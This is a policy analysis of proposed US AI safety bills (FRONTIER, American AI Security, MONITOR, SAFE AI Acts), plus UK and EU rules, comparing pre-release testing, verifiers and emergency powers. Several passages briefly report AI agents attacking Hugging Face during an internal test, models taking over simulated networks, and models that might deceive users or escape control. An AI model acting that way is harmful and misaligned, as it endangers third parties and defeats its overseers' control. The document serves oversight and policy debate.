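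The Amazon finding shows how much the weighting of the four scores would matter. Anthropic says the finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would score low on new ability. But the trick was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high on ease of use. A rule that added up the four scores could treat the finding as moderately serious, while one that required a large gain in ability would ignore it. Companies that sell the models have an interest in which rule the government adopts.

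The government could combine the two approaches by setting the procedure in advance and leaving the judgment to experts. A score above a secret threshold could trigger an automatic hold of, say, 30 days. Officials would then have to lift the hold or give the company written reasons for keeping it, and a court could review those reasons in private if they were classified. The June order can't authorize even this limited hold, because it rules out compulsory clearance. Export controls apply mainly to foreigners, so Congress would have to create the power, as several bills propose.

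## Which compulsory regimes have been proposed, and what would they fix?

Only Congress could create a general power to hold back a dangerous model, and by early December 2026 its members had proposed four main designs, none of which is law. The proposals respond to four weaknesses in the current system: developers disclose too little, nobody has shown that the tests predict a catastrophe, government testers lack money and guaranteed access, and nobody has to act on a bad result.

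*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the four designs: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth, the American AI Security Act, would send new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

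Congress has considered similar ideas. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* proposed a federal testing program, partly to give lawmakers data for later rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have written CAISI into law, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's regular appropriation, though Congress would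 still have had to provide the money.

In return, the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state law made it harmful on balance. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

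The July version covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
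| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed private verifier |

As in Illinois, the auditor only checks compliance. The verifier has to judge whether the framework and protections are good enough, and can see unredacted records at any time.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier gets a license only if the regulator finds its proposed benchmarks and methods adequate. One reason for revoking the license is that the verifier's methods have become obsolete. Another is that a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

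A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and defying the order can cost $10 million a day. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. That limit might have prevented the improvised export ban on Anthropic's models in June, though officials could still have cited other grounds.

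The July bill defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, because it counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt. But it defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the June draft did. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft didn't require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July bill does, so it would exclude a model that helped with twenty separate attacks killing five people each.

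Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Obernolte hasn't signed on. Trahan had published a summary but no full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

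### A deadline for the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

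The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Substantially modifying the model would require another review.

Of the four proposals, this bill is the closest to a compulsory version of the June 2026 executive order. It would fix the order's main defect by attaching consequences to the NSA's findings. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had objected in May that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. But the bill's list of dangers concerns misuse, so a model that tended to deceive its users or escape their control might pass.

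### Approval before release, or evaluators inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and asked for comments. They promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

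SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

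SAFE is the strongest of the three designs compared, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. In 2026, AI models took only about seven months to go from first completely taking over UK AISI's older simulated network to defeating its much harder replacement. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but the government might have to use them before it had the evaluators it needed to judge when to do so.

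| | FRONTIER | American AI Security | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Developers of covered foundation models | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| What developers must share | Public reports; unredacted records to the verifier | Model access, training details, safety tests, release plans | – | Safety frameworks, incident reports, access for evaluators |
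| Who tests | Private verifiers | NSA | Private verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Standard | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | NSA's judgment of weapons and cyber risks | – | Set by government |
| Who can block a release | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| If the review is late | Release doesn't wait for it | Release allowed after the deadline | Model presumably waits | – |
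| State laws | Stronger ones survive in the revised version | – | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

The dashes mark points the published summaries leave open. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 is less detailed, but it is closer to the original proposal because NIST would write the standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that government and independent experts would test models continuously, and that auditors would confirm that a model met federal safeguards before its release. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January.

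### A dangerous result in week three

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model, and testing starts on day 0. On day 18, the model takes over a well-defended test network in most of its attempts.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's testers could see this themselves. They would have 12 days left, or 42 with the extension, to repeat the test and recommend, for example, that only vetted security companies get the model. The developer would have to follow that recommendation before releasing the model.

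Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer's own staff would probably see a new test result first. The verifier could read the logs at any time, but the bill's summary gives no deadline for the developer to send it new results. The developer would also have to report a catastrophic risk to the regulator, even if only its own staff used the model.

The verifier would then have to decide whether the risk was imminent. If it decided on day 20 that it was, the rest might go as follows.

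| Day | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | NSA sees the result | Developer sees the result |
| 20 | NSA works on recommendations | Verifier decides the risk is imminent |
| 23 | | Verifier's deadline for telling the Commerce Secretary |
| 25 | | Secretary issues a provisional order |
| 30 | NSA's deadline, unless extended | |
| 60 | Extended deadline; if the NSA hasn't finished, the developer can release | |
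| 70 | | Provisional order expires; Secretary replaces it with a final one |
| 160 | | Final order expires unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |

The Secretary's action on day 25 is an assumption, because the 72-hour limit applies to the verifier and the Secretary has no deadline or duty to issue an order. The verifier might also conclude that the risk wasn't imminent, since a success on a test network with the safeguards off doesn't mean an attack is coming. The verifier could then tell the developer to strengthen its protections, but the emergency power would not apply.

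FRONTIER's supporters see this gap too. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Which weaknesses each bill addresses

| Bill | Incomplete disclosure | Unproven tests | Lack of capacity | No duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Mostly fixed for the verifier, less so for government | Verifiers can improve their methods | Relies on a new private industry | Verifier must report an emergency; Secretary may act |
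| American AI Security | Fixed for models up for release | Not addressed | Uses an existing agency but adds no clear funding | Developer generally must follow recommendations |
| MONITOR | Depends on what applicants must submit | Depends on the standard for approval | Relies on private verifiers | A model without approval stays off the market |
| SAFE AI | Evaluators can see for themselves | Government can set and revise standards | Needs many more government evaluators | Secretary may block a release |

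Disclosure is the easiest of the four to fix by law. Every bill published in enough detail to assess would let someone outside the company see its evidence. FRONTIER would still depend partly on insiders to report what a verifier missed, but its July version gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

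The important choice in a duty to act is what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, the model presumably stays off the market. Under FRONTIER, it goes on sale, and under the American AI Security Act, it can go on sale once the deadline has passed. An administration that disliked regulation could therefore weaken the last two bills by leaving posts empty. An administration that disliked a particular company could hold up that company's model under MONITOR by doing the same.

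None of the bills can prove that the tests work. They can only pay for better ones and let officials change them.

### Could any of them pass?

Bills from this Congress expire in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

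Trump might well veto a compulsory regime. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia that relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits. Since then, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

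### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government it formed hadn't passed such a law by December 2026. The government now wants countries to agree on international principles first.

A British law could require developers to give UK AISI access to a model as a condition of selling it in Britain. That would help if a company were merely reluctant, but it would help less if the White House again asked companies to withhold new models from the institute. A developer facing contradictory demands might delay its British launch.

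Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European AI Office the power to test models. The Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether the company complies with the Act, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts, and a company that refuses access can be fined. If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

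But a release doesn't wait for such an investigation, and a recall couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

### Would the testers become a bottleneck?

How well a compulsory review works depends on the people who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the release gate in a similar proposal would bind "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If the reviewers are slow, either useful models are delayed or dangerous ones are released unchecked.

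The number of reviews should be manageable. Suppose five developers each release two new models a year and make three substantial modifications. At 30 days per review, the average number under way at any time would be

25 × 30/365 ≈ 2,

or about four if every review took 60 days. But releases cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on September 22, 2026, and a team that can handle two reviews on average may suddenly have six.

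The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers. Gottheimer similarly argues that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Under FRONTIER, developers would choose their own verifiers, and officials would still have to judge the verifiers' work.

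The July bill provides very little for the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks, verifiers and modified models. A serious bill would probably need roughly the funding in the June draft, which was $100 million a year.

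### Would the rules favor the biggest companies?

OpenAI can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. But Representative Scott Franklin, who introduced FRONTIER with Obernolte, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small developer of a frontier model would have to do little more than publish reports.

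The thresholds may be too high. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years but earned only $4 billion wouldn't need a verifier, however dangerous its model was. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Industry groups worry more about having to follow different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and wants one national standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue, but this depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. A federal minimum would replace only the weaker state rules, so companies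 would still have to follow the stricter ones.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, on the left, proposes a framework that would cover far more companies. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes, it would require every AI company to have a federal charter and high-risk systems to be proven safe in isolated government facilities. Companies could not avoid the rules by staying small, but new companies would face a much heavier burden.

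### Would a law freeze bad tests in place?

A statute that named a particular benchmark would soon be useless. Fathom says that FRONTIER names none, and that the threat of losing their licenses could push competing verifiers to keep improving their methods.

That threat may be weak because catastrophes are rare. Careless and careful verifiers could both go ten years without a catastrophe, so the regulator would struggle to tell them apart by results.

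FRONTIER's standard is also very hard to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe it might cause would do $1 trillion in damage. The model should pass if the chance of that catastrophe is below 2%, since 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. The verifier would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and no existing test can do that. The developer would presumably also have the best data on the benefits, and a reason to estimate them generously.

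Rules about how developers test, such as registration and a minimum token budget, would be easier to enforce, and officials could replace them as methods improve.

### What about foreign and downloadable models?

No American bill can stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. A separate bill from Gottheimer would keep Chinese downloadable models off government devices, but criminals could still use them to harm people.

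But UK AISI found in mid-2026 that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. While that gap lasts, a one- or two-month review of the leading American models gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that will later spread. If the gap shrank to a month, the review would mostly delay American companies. Cantwell wants common safety standards with allies and an emergency communication channel with China. These measures address the problem more directly, though neither would create a right to test Chinese models.

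FRONTIER treats an American developer's release of model weights as a substantial modification that needs its own risk assessment. The assessment has to come before the release, because a 45- or 90-day emergency order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What about use inside the company?

A check before public release may come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were still in an internal test.

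Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI systems to be slowed or shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

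SAFE addresses this objection best because its evaluators would test a model before staff could use it. FRONTIER's emergency orders can also restrict internal use. The American AI Security Act addresses it less well, because the developer could presumably use a model internally for months before preparing it for release.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before the model can help build its successor. Amodei says Anthropic already does many of the things in his outline, so such a law might require fewer changes from it than from its rivals.

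Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing AI development isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Officials enforcing the ban would have to decide which models are too powerful, and researchers have no agreed test for that.
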